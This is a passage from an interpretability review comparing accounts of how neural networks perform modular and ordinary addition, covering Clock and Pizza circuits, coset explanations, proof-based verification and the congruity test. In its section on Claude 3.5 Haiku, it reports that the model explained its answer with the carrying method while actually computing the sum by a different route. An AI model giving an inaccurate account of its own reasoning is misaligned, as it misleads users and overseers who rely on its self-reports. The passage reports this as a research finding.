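The claim is therefore falsifiable. A trained network with embeddings would refute it if the network added correctly while most of its first-layer neurons had no dominant frequency. A family of such networks whose frequency count grew in proportion to n would refute the logarithmic part. However, neither test depends on the idea of approximate cosets. The first tests the simple neuron model and the second tests the frequency count, and we could state both the model and the count without mentioning remainders. The workshop abstract nearly does so when it describes the approximate theorem as "composing a small number of sinusoidal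 features".

### Two meanings of "algorithm"

McCracken and colleagues define a model's algorithm as the strategy of the whole network, including how its frequencies combine. They point out that earlier researchers used "algorithm" for what a circuit does at one frequency. Under that narrower definition, Zhong and colleagues could report that a single network learns several solutions at once.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the two meanings are separated. At each frequency, two networks can use different methods to turn a and b into a wave in a + b, and still combine the frequencies in the same way. Nobody had disputed how the frequencies are combined, since the Clock and the Pizza, as Zhong and colleagues describe them, both add up logits from several frequencies. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem unifies the two mainly by describing this step, which they already shared.

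McCracken and colleagues place their algorithm at the computational level in Marr's scheme, where any two accurate networks are the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later claimed that the two transformers also have equivalent representations at a single frequency, which is a stronger claim because it concerns the circuits that Zhong and colleagues had distinguished.

In follow-up work, McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues (2026) extended the template to networks that learn to combine elements of elementary p-groups, in *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*. The standard example of this task is adding two lists of numbers position by position, with every sum taken modulo the same prime p. They report that the networks learn a "multidimensional Chinese remainder theorem" and that the neurons activate solely on cosets. For lists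 of two or more numbers, exact cosets exist even though p is prime, because each wave has the same height at many lists. The coset language therefore fits this task better than addition modulo 59. Three of the six authors also worked on the original claim, so this is not an independent check.

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) comes closer to one, because it examines an architecture that McCracken and colleagues did not test. A recurrent network reads its inputs one at a time and updates an internal state after each. The trained network placed the inputs on circles at a few frequencies, as the template predicts, and its last layer contained waves in a + b. The paper identifies the algorithm as Fourier multiplication, which is another name for the Clock.

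## Checking a classification by substitution and proof

Most of the evidence so far is that a neuron's preactivations look like a sine wave, or that a cluster's look like a disc. Even a close resemblance can leave out features that matter, such as the weak second waves that Yip and colleagues found to have a large effect on the logits.

One stronger check is to replace parts of the network with what the claimed algorithm prescribes and see whether the network still works. Nanda and colleagues did this in some of their ablations, and Zhong and colleagues did something similar when they isolated single circles. A second check is to use the claim to prove that the network answers at least a certain share of inputs correctly.

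### Replacing neurons with sine waves

McCracken and colleagues tested the simple neuron model by substitution. They fitted the model's formula to the preactivations of every first-layer neuron, replaced the real values with the fitted ones, and measured the altered network's accuracy. For neurons in later layers, the formula had separate waves in a and b at every frequency present in the first layer. With five frequencies, 20 numbers (a height and a phase for each of ten waves) are fitted to 3,481 preactivations, so a good fit is unlikely to come from the formula's flexibility alone.

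The networks had one to four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. McCracken and colleagues tested every combination of ten learning rates and 16 strengths of weight decay, training ten networks for each. A combination passed only if all ten networks still had perfect accuracy after the replacement. They do not give a total, but they report that a large share of the combinations passed, both for MLPs and for the two kinds of transformer.

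The simple neuron formula fitted the first layer very well for every architecture and network depth. Separate waves in a and b were still enough to keep accuracy at 100% in the later layers of MLPs, but the fits for the later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b. Some neurons in these transformer layers were simple, some had only a wave in a + b, and some combined the two.

The first-layer result is evidence against the Clock. Replacing the neurons with separate waves removes any products that learnable attention had supplied, so if the network still gets every answer right, it does not need those products to rank the right answer first.

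Perfect accuracy is a lenient standard, though. In one network with n = 91, McCracken and colleagues multiplied every weight attached to a cluster's neurons by a random factor. The loss stayed stable even with factors that typically ranged from about 0.8 to 1.25. A network that tolerates this much noise will probably tolerate a slightly wrong formula too. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss after their replacements, which can reveal errors too small to change accuracy.

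The result for MLPs is also hard to reconcile with the shapes Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found. Their MLP-Concat networks received the two embeddings side by side, as did the MLPs in the substitution test, but their second-layer preactivations formed circles. Circles require waves in a + b, and separate waves would explain none of the variance in such a neuron. The reason for the difference is unclear, but training settings may be part of it, since they mattered a lot in transformers. In two-layer transformers with 2,048 neurons per layer, separate waves gave the best fit for almost all second-layer neurons under the best settings, but only in a small part of the grid.

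### The Pizza's ReLU layer as an integral

To see where waves in a + b come from, we need to know what ReLU neurons do to separate waves in a and b. Zhong and colleagues had run the network on every input and confirmed that the Pizza's ReLU layer doubles the midpoint's angle, but this did not explain the doubling. Yip and colleagues found an explanation in the waves' phases. In their main network, a constant-attention transformer, each neuron's outgoing wave had almost exactly twice the phase of its incoming waves, and the phases covered the whole circle.

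(Yip and colleagues number the attention rates the opposite way from Zhong and colleagues, so it is safer to go by the words "constant attention".)

As before, let t = w(a+b)/2 and m = cos(w(a−b)/2). A neuron with phase φ for both inputs has preactivation 2m cos(t + φ), and its weight to answer c is cos(wc + 2φ). We want to sum the contributions of all neurons in the cluster.

1. Take the positive factor 2|m| outside the ReLU. If m is negative, the cosine inside changes sign, which is the same as adding 180° to φ. This adds a full turn to 2φ, so the sum over all phases does not change.
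2. Replace the sum over neurons by an integral over a full turn of phases:
   ∫ ReLU(cos(t + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ.
3. Substitute θ = t + φ. Since 2t = w(a+b), the second factor becomes cos(2θ − w(a+b−c)).
4. Expand this factor into cos 2θ · cos(w(a+b−c)) + sin 2θ · sin(w(a+b−c)). ReLU(cos θ) has the same value at θ and −θ, so the sine part cancels.
5. The ReLU is positive only between −90° and 90°, where the integral of cos θ · cos 2θ is 2/3.

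The result is (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c)). Multiplying it by the factor from the first step gives a cluster logit proportional to |m| cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the Pizza algorithm's formula.

Up to scale, the earlier recipe with absolute values is the same sum with four neurons, at phases of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. More phases give a better approximation. Yip and colleagues also show that the argument does not depend on the exact shape of the ReLU. Any function with the right symmetry gives cos(w(a+b−c)) times a factor that doesn't depend on c. They use this to include the weaker second waves in the same calculation.

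### How close the network comes to the integral

A real cluster has a limited number of neurons, so it can only approximate the integral. Yip and colleagues treat each neuron as a rectangle under the curve. The rectangle's height is the curve's value at the neuron's phase, and its width comes from the strength of the neuron's weights.

At frequency 12, the phases in the paper's main network are 0.054 radians (about 3°) apart on average, which implies about 116 neurons. The gaps vary almost as much as they would if the phases were random. With equal widths, 116 random phases would typically approximate the integral with an error of roughly 30% of its usual size. The trained network's error is only 5%, so the widths probably compensate for much of the unevenness.

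That 5% comes from trying every possible sum. Yip and colleagues also derived an error bound without running the network on any input. The curve is never steeper than 2, so at a distance x from its neuron's phase, a rectangle's height is wrong by at most 2x. Adding these limits over all rectangles bounds the total error for every a, b and c. A second term allows for outgoing phases that are not exactly twice the incoming ones. Calculating the bound takes time proportional to the number of neurons.

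| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, relative to the integral | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proven limit | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

A limit below 1 is better than assuming that the integral is always 0, which takes no understanding of the network. The limits are still 10 to 20 times the actual errors because the method adds up the rectangles' errors as if none cancelled, although those of neighbouring rectangles partly do. The table covers only the absolute-value half of the ReLU. When Yip and colleagues bounded the whole ReLU at once, their best limit at frequency 12 was 0.55, worse than the 0.42 from assuming 0. At the other three frequencies, the limits were between 0.34 and 0.40.

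They trained 151 networks to see how general this is. In 100 of them, each neuron's incoming waves had the same main frequency as its outgoing waves. In 78 of these 100, the rule that the phase doubles held well at every key frequency (R² above 0.9). The 100 networks had 358 clusters, one for each key frequency in each network, and in 295 of them (82%) the actual errors were all below 0.1. For those 295 clusters, the median limit on the integration error was 0.40, compared with 0.85 from assuming 0.

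This adds substantially to the original Pizza account because it explains why so many neurons work on one circle and what each contributes. However, the limits apply only to the sum over neurons and do not guarantee that the network gives the right answer on any input.

### Why later layers contain waves in a + b

The same calculation shows what a second-layer neuron can receive from a first-layer cluster. We only need to replace the weights to the answer c with the weights to that neuron. If those weights follow twice the phase, as cos(2φ + ψ) for some fixed angle ψ, the second-layer neuron receives a multiple of

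|m| cos(w(a+b) − ψ),

which is a wave in a + b whose height depends on a − b. If they follow the phase itself, as cos(φ + ψ), it receives a multiple of

cos(wa − ψ) + cos(wb − ψ),

which is another simple neuron. A mixture of the two patterns gives a mixture of waves. These are the three kinds of neuron that McCracken and colleagues found in the later layers of transformers.

The logits of an accurate network must contain waves in a + b, so the network has to convert separate waves in a and b into waves in a + b at some point. If separate waves are enough in every hidden layer of an MLP, the conversion happens only between the final hidden layer and the logits. Transformers start the conversion earlier. McCracken and colleagues describe this difference but do not explain it. The difference also depends on the training settings, so comparing first layers may miss differences between deeper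 networks.

### A parallel dispute over permutations

Researchers had a similar disagreement about networks that combine permutations, and in that case one group did attempt a proof for the whole network. A permutation of five objects is a way of rearranging them, and there are 120. Given two permutations x and y, the network must name the result of applying y and then x. The order matters, and there are 14,400 input pairs. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks with separate embeddings for x and y and one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, much like MLP-Concat. They used the same task and architecture as the two earlier groups whose explanations they compare.

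Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed in 2023 that such networks use matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their permutations. An irreducible representation is one that we cannot split into smaller ones, and it plays the part that a frequency plays in modular addition. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the proposed algorithm has three steps:

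1. Turn x and y into matrices.
2. Multiply the matrices with the help of the ReLU neurons.
3. Multiply the result by the inverse of the matrix for each possible answer z, and use the sum of the diagonal entries as the logit. This sum is highest for the right answer.

In modular addition, the matrix for a number is a rotation, and the sum in the third step is 2 cos(w(a+b−c)), so this algorithm extends the Clock to other tasks.

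In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same task and found that the network used cosets instead. A typical coset here is the set of all 24 permutations that send object 1 to place 3. They reported that a neuron's inputs from x and y cancel when the combined permutation is in a particular coset. Otherwise the neuron can fire, and its outgoing weights then favour answers outside that coset. With enough neurons, the network can rule out every wrong answer.

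McCracken and colleagues take the second finding to refute the first. They also use it to connect permutations with modular addition, conjecturing that networks trained on any task of this kind learn cosets or approximate cosets. Their preprint does not mention Wu and colleagues, who had already concluded that both findings about the weights were correct.

### One circuit behind both descriptions

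Wu and colleagues explain the two findings with a single circuit. For the most common representation, we can describe the circuit without matrices. Each of the five places k has a different number a_k, and the circuit has one neuron for each of the 25 pairs of places (i, j).

- The neuron takes the number of the place that x sends to i, subtracts the number of the place to which y sends j, and applies ReLU.
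- When it fires, it lowers the logit of every answer z that sends j to i.

Suppose z is the right answer and sends j to i. Then y sends j to some place, and x sends that same place to i. The two numbers are equal, so their difference is 0 and the neuron outputs 0. Therefore, no neuron lowers the logit of the right answer.

For a wrong answer, some of the five comparisons involve two different places. The five differences still add up to 0, because each place's number appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They are not all 0, so at least one is positive. The neuron for that difference lowers the wrong answer's logit, so the right answer always has the highest logit.

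Both earlier descriptions fit these neurons. A neuron's input from x depends only on which place x sends to i, so it is the same for all 24 permutations that send the same place to i, as in the coset account. Apart from an additive constant, its weights also come from a single irreducible representation, as in the matrix account. Wu and colleagues prove that weights with both properties must have the form their circuit requires. One property alone is not enough. For instance, the sum of the diagonal entries comes from one representation, but it is highest at a single permutation, so it is not constant on cosets.

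Their account also explains why two representations of the same size appeared with very different frequency in the 2023 results. The more common one needs only 5² = 25 neurons, but the other needs at least 10² = 100, because the smallest set of vectors that its matrices permute has ten members instead of five.

McCracken and colleagues independently made a similar correction for modular addition. Some embedding weights in their networks were larger than 1, and a rotation matrix cannot contain such entries. They suggest that the embeddings contain scaled projections of the matrices (weighted combinations of their entries) instead of the matrices themselves. For modular addition, such a projection is a cosine wave with its own height and phase.

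### Testing the accounts by what they can prove

Wu and colleagues then measured how much they could prove about a network's accuracy from each explanation. They used the compact proofs method of Jason Gross and colleagues, who had applied it to networks that find the largest of several numbers. The method turns an explanation into a program, called a verifier, that calculates a lower limit on the network's accuracy. The limit must be valid even if the explanation is wrong.

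1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network.
2. Calculate a lower limit for the right answer's lead over the other answers in the idealised network.
3. Calculate an upper limit for how much the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones in a wrong answer's favour.
4. Count the input pairs for which the lead is larger than the difference. On these pairs, the real network must be right.

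With their circuit, the lead is the same for every input pair, so the second step needs only one run of the idealised network. The verifier's total running time grows with the square of the number of permutations, while the time to test every input grows with the cube.

They trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects and compared three ways of guaranteeing accuracy:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
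|---|---|---|
| Test every input pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset account | 0% | not given |
| Wu and colleagues' circuit, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Wu and colleagues' circuit, the 55 networks without a known deviation | 91.7% | not given separately |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and 0% for roughly half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not follow the circuit. In some, the numbers a_k differed between neurons when they should have been the same. These networks also had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poorer solution. Others lacked neurons for some pairs of places, and Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum by numerical integration, as in the Pizza.

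The proofs therefore revealed a gap that the descriptive checks had missed. Every network that Wu and colleagues examined had both weights from a single representation and weights that were constant on cosets, even when the proof failed. The causal interventions that Stander and colleagues performed had also been consistent with the coset account. But when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm, the results were again consistent with that account.

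The accuracy guarantee separated the coset account from the new circuit, but it did not establish whether the coset account or the original matrix account was correct. The comparison includes no separate verifier for the matrix account, which does not explain how the ReLU neurons multiply matrices. The coset account's 0% does not refute that account either, because its verifier must use worst-case assumptions for everything the account leaves open, and Wu and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic.

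### Using a guarantee to compare two networks

Testing every input can establish a network's accuracy even if the network has only memorised a table. A proof of accuracy is therefore informative about the network's method only if an explanation of that method makes the proof shorter than testing every input.

If the same verifier guarantees nearly 100% accuracy for two networks in much less time than testing every input would take, each network must be close to an idealised network of the same type. This is better evidence of a shared method than similar plots. The two idealised networks may still use different representations and different numbers a_k, just as two Clocks may use different frequencies. Whether to ignore such differences depends on the equivalence criterion, not on the proof. If the verifier guarantees only 0% accuracy for one of the networks, we learn even less, because that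 network may run another algorithm or run the same one too imprecisely for the proof to work.

Proof length need not match the distinction between the Clock and the Pizza either. In an idealised Clock, the right answer's lead is the same for every input pair, so checking one pair is enough. In an idealised Pizza, the lead depends on a − b, so for n = 59 we need to check 30 of the 3,481 pairs. An idealised MLP-Concat with evenly spread phases has the same logits as the Clock, so it also needs only one check, even though its neurons add their inputs as the Pizza's do.

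## Comparing networks whose algorithm is unknown

Substitution and proof both start from a candidate algorithm. Sun and Toneva propose a test for cases where nobody has one. The test is based on their principle that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

This principle lets us compare descriptions by comparing sets of networks. Nobody can list every network in such a set, so the test uses samples.

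### The congruity test

1. In each network, find parts that have no effect on its answers for the task, such as attention heads outside its circuit.
2. Make variants of the network by altering those parts. Each variant should keep the network's interpretation, because the altered parts played no role in it.
3. Draw two variants of each network, run all four on the same inputs and record their hidden activations.
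4. Check whether the two variants of network 1 are at least as close to each other as one of them is to a variant of network 2. Score 1 if they are and 0 if not. Then do the same from network 2's side.
5. Repeat this for n rounds, add up the scores to get s, and calculate

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

The distance in step 4 is the error that remains after fitting the best linear map from each network's activations to the other's. If the two families of variants are indistinguishable, each comparison is like a coin toss, so s/n and the congruity are both about 1. If variants of the same network are always closer, s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0. If they are closer 90% of the time, the congruity is 0.2.

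The formula can also give a high score to families that differ. Suppose network 1's variants are widely scattered and network 2's are clustered in the middle of them. A variant of network 1 is then usually closer to network 2 than to another variant of network 1, so the comparison from network 1's side scores 0, while the comparison from network 2's side scores 1. The formula combines these into a perfect congruity of 1. Reporting the two scores separately would reveal the difference.

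### Results on known algorithms

Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once, a task with known solutions. They wrote six methods in RASP, a programming language whose programs compile into transformers. Four methods sort the list first and then check it, for example by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates by counting. For each method, the researchers trained 100 networks, with 2 to 6 layers and embeddings of 32 to 2,048 entries, to follow the hand-built transformer.

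Networks that followed the same method had high congruity. The average was 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Congruity therefore seems to measure degrees of similarity, although someone still has to decide whether 0.43 means one algorithm or four. (If the 0.43 includes comparisons of each method with itself, which score close to 1, the average between different sorting methods is only about 0.24.)

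Sun and Toneva next compared language models on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and a different one across the sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by altering attention heads outside the known circuit, and compared activations on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the smaller Pythia models scored higher than expected with a GPT-2 model, and the reason is unclear.

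This agrees with the earlier circuit studies, but GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training data and design. Those differences could make their activations easy to tell apart even if both families used the same algorithm. A harder test would compare two models from the same family that solve a task differently.

The calibration also did not test the method used to make the language-model variants. It used newly trained networks with different architectures, while the language-model variants were copies of one network with a few heads altered. Altered copies are likely to stay much closer to each other, which makes any two networks easier to distinguish and lowers their congruity.

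Scores from different tasks are not on a common scale either. In a third experiment, GPT-2 predicting the next word and GPT-2 labelling parts of speech had a congruity of 0.48, higher than the average among the sorting methods. A score is therefore hard to interpret without a control on the same task.

### What a test on Clocks and Pizzas would need

None of these three experiments involves modular addition, and no one seems to have published a run of the test on Clock and Pizza networks. Such a run would face several problems.

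A small network may have almost nothing outside its circuit. Sun and Toneva point out that their test doesn't require finding the whole circuit, only some parts that are safe to alter, and that researchers can find these with little compute. But if a network has no such parts, its variants are identical and the distance between them is 0. Both comparisons then score 1 in every round, so the congruity is 0, even between a network and a shuffled copy of itself. Training variants from a hand-built Clock and a hand-built Pizza, as in the calibration, would avoid this problem.

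Frequencies are another difficulty, because two Clocks with different frequencies would look like different algorithms under linear maps. Remapping each frequency cluster and comparing the networks cluster by cluster would be better than adding copies with renamed numbers to each family. With those copies, variants of the same network would also have different frequencies, and nearly all distances would be equally large.

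We should also have several networks of each kind, all with the same architecture, so that Clock–Clock and Pizza–Pizza pairs can serve as controls. We would have to compare layers separately, because the published Clock and Pizza models both form a disc in the first layer at the frequencies examined.

The theory behind the test would give little support here. Sun and Toneva prove that if two interpretations are within ε of each other, then

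ε ≥ (D − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1).

D is the distance between the networks' activations, Δ limits the difference between their outputs, and L limits how strongly small changes in a circuit affect the activations. For each network, δ is the error in linearly predicting every layer from the output and the output from every layer. In modular addition, the early layers contain separate waves in a and b, while the logits contain waves in a + b. These two kinds of wave are uncorrelated, so each δ is about as large as the activations. The numerator is then unlikely to be positive, and the bound gives no information. We could still run the test, but its result would depend on calibration alone.

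### Addition on a helix

Researchers also disagree about which algorithm pretrained language models use for ordinary addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that the models use a form of the Clock. They studied three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

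The researchers fitted the activations for each number a with a weighted combination of nine quantities: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a helix because it combines circles with a straight line. Sums go up to 198, and the line is needed to distinguish those that differ by 100, such as 36 and 136, which have the same position on every circle because all four periods divide 100.

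One test of whether GPT-J uses the helix is to run the model on a sum with a different first number, replace that number's activations with the fitted helix for a, and measure how much the logit of a + b rises. The largest rise at any layer was 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations of a, 6.13 for the nine directions of greatest variation, and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. On three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the directions of greatest variation, so it probably doesn't capture everything that GPT-J stores about a number.

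They then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position.
2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert this helix into logits.

About 1% of the neurons were enough for 80% of the prompts. When the researchers replaced these neurons' preactivations with fitted waves in a, b and a + b, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance.

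Kantamneni and Tegmark identify the Clock by the helix for a + b, but this criterion does not exclude the Pizza. The model's neurons in layers 14 to 18 mostly receive separate waves in a and b, and their combined output is a wave in a + b. The ReLU layer of a Pizza network does the same. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model creates the helix with the Clock's multiplication formulas, but they say they could not isolate this step. Their results are good evidence for a helix but weak evidence for the Clock over the Pizza.

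### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and concluded that the models use no single algorithm. The study also covered Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and included subtraction, multiplication and division.

Their main results are for Llama3-8B. They swapped activations between prompts to find the circuit for each operation, and these circuits accounted for 96% of the model's performance. Within a circuit, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer did most of the computation. Many of these neurons activate according to a simple rule. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the logit of 158, and other neurons raise it further.

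The researchers defined several types of rule, such as "the first number is even", and an automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type. Deleting all neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts to which the rule applied, and had less effect on other prompts. In Pythia, deleting 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to a prompt brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they tested.

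These deletions show that the neurons matter and have fairly specific effects, but not that the neurons are uncoordinated. A neuron in a modular addition network also responds to a pattern of inputs and slightly raises the logits of a group of answers, so we could call a whole cluster a bag of heuristics even though its neurons work together. Their phases are spread around the circle so that their errors cancel. Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons by type and did not test for this kind of coordination.

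They also cite the model's mistakes as evidence against an algorithm, since a true algorithm would work on every input, but a noisy version of an algorithm makes mistakes too. They found that wrongly answered prompts had more applicable neurons on average, but that the neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower. Imprecise waves could produce the same result.

### A rough sum and an exact last digit

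Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. To replace its MLPs, they trained 30 million "features", each active on few inputs and often easy to interpret, and traced how these features affect each other on a given prompt.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that the model computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum, with a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60" leading to one for "the sum is near 92". The other path finds the last digit, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leading to one for "the sum ends in 5". The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method needs no carrying, as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. However, when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

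The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model predicted the year 1995 for volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. This amounts to adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

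This swap is direct evidence about one step in one context. The wider account is less certain because the replacement only approximates the model, and the researchers say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### How far the three accounts conflict

| Study | Main intervention | What it compares | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | replace activations with fitted helices | how the model represents a, b and a + b | Clock |
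| Nikankin and colleagues | delete neurons that follow a given rule | what single neurons respond to and promote | many separate heuristics |
| Lindsey and colleagues | suppress or swap features | the paths between features on a prompt | a rough path and an exact path |

The three accounts agree more than their names suggest. At the level of an abstract template, they all describe a model that combines approximate size with exact remainders. The circle of period 10 represents the last digit, and the straight line and the circle of period 100 represent the approximate size. Rules about even numbers correspond to period 2, and rules about ranges correspond to the rough path.

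A lookup table and a helix can coexist in one neuron. Three cosine waves with amplitude 1 and periods 2, 5 and 10, all peaking at 6, add up to 3 for numbers that end in 6 and to at most 0.5 for all others. If a neuron receives these waves for a and similar ones for b that peak at 9, its preactivation is 6 when a ends in 6 and b ends in 9, and at most 3.5 otherwise. With a threshold of 4, the neuron is an entry in a lookup table, although its inputs are all waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix would fit this neuron well, Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a heuristic, and Lindsey and colleagues might find it as a "6 + 9" feature.

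Researchers still disagree about whether the model computes a + b using smooth waves whose errors cancel or separate table entries. The methods may favour different answers. A fit that contains only waves and a line cannot return a table, while features trained to be active on few inputs may split a smooth wave into separate entries. Applying all three methods to one model would help separate the model's properties from those of the methods.

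There may also be no general answer. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that, for models trained on addition from scratch, the result depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens, the units of text it processes. When an answer took several tokens, each was a sum modulo 1,000 and circles appeared. When it fit in one token, several strategies worked, and which representation appeared depended on the optimiser. The studies by Kantamneni and Tegmark and by Nikankin and colleagues both used numbers that fit in one token.

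Two other papers from 2026 continue both lines of work. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* builds on the heuristics account and examines whether the same neurons handle symbols, word problems and code. *Close enough?* describes research that links accuracy to how closely the model's representation of the answer follows sine waves, and other research that traces errors in ten-digit sums to a noisy carry signal. Addition modulo 59 with one token per number has no carry between digits, so neither the Clock nor the Pizza includes a carry step.

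### Which tools carry over

Interventions transfer best to networks whose algorithm is unknown. Swapping activations, deleting neurons and substituting fitted formulas all work even when the task isn't cyclic, and the three studies depend on them. Fourier analysis also transfers when the task is cyclic. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) applied the two-dimensional Fourier transform to small multilingual models trained on modular arithmetic. Keeping only the average and five Fourier components of the MLP activations was enough to preserve the models' solutions.

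For ordinary addition, the researcher has to choose the range over which to look for waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark used the numbers from 0 to 359 because 360 has many divisors, and they note that their Fourier results are sensitive to this choice. With addition modulo 59, the task fixes the range.

Neuron remapping fails altogether. Multiplying every number by 3 modulo 100 keeps sums correct modulo 100, but it sends the neighbours 36 and 37 to 8 and 11, so it destroys the approximate sizes that the rough path uses. The frequencies for periods 2, 5 and 10 also share factors with 100, so no renaming of the numbers can turn them into frequency 1.

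Distance irrelevance becomes unreliable because a − b no longer wraps around. When a and b range from 0 to 99, 100 pairs have difference 0 but only one has difference 99. The possible sums also vary with the difference, so a model that is less certain about large sums could appear to depend on a − b.

Nobody can test every input either. The 10,000 two-digit sums are easy to run, but the feature for 6 + 9 also responds to citations and tables, and no list covers all such contexts. A proof of accuracy could cover at most a fixed set of prompts, and even that proof would require bounding the effects of billions of weights.

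The congruity test, however, may suit language models better than small networks, because much more of a language model lies outside the circuit for addition. In GPT-J, 20 of the 448 attention heads account for 83.9% of the effect of all heads on addition, so researchers have many other heads they could try altering to make variants. They could then compare GPT-J with Pythia-6.9B on the same 10,000 sums without first deciding whether either model uses a Clock or a bag of heuristics.
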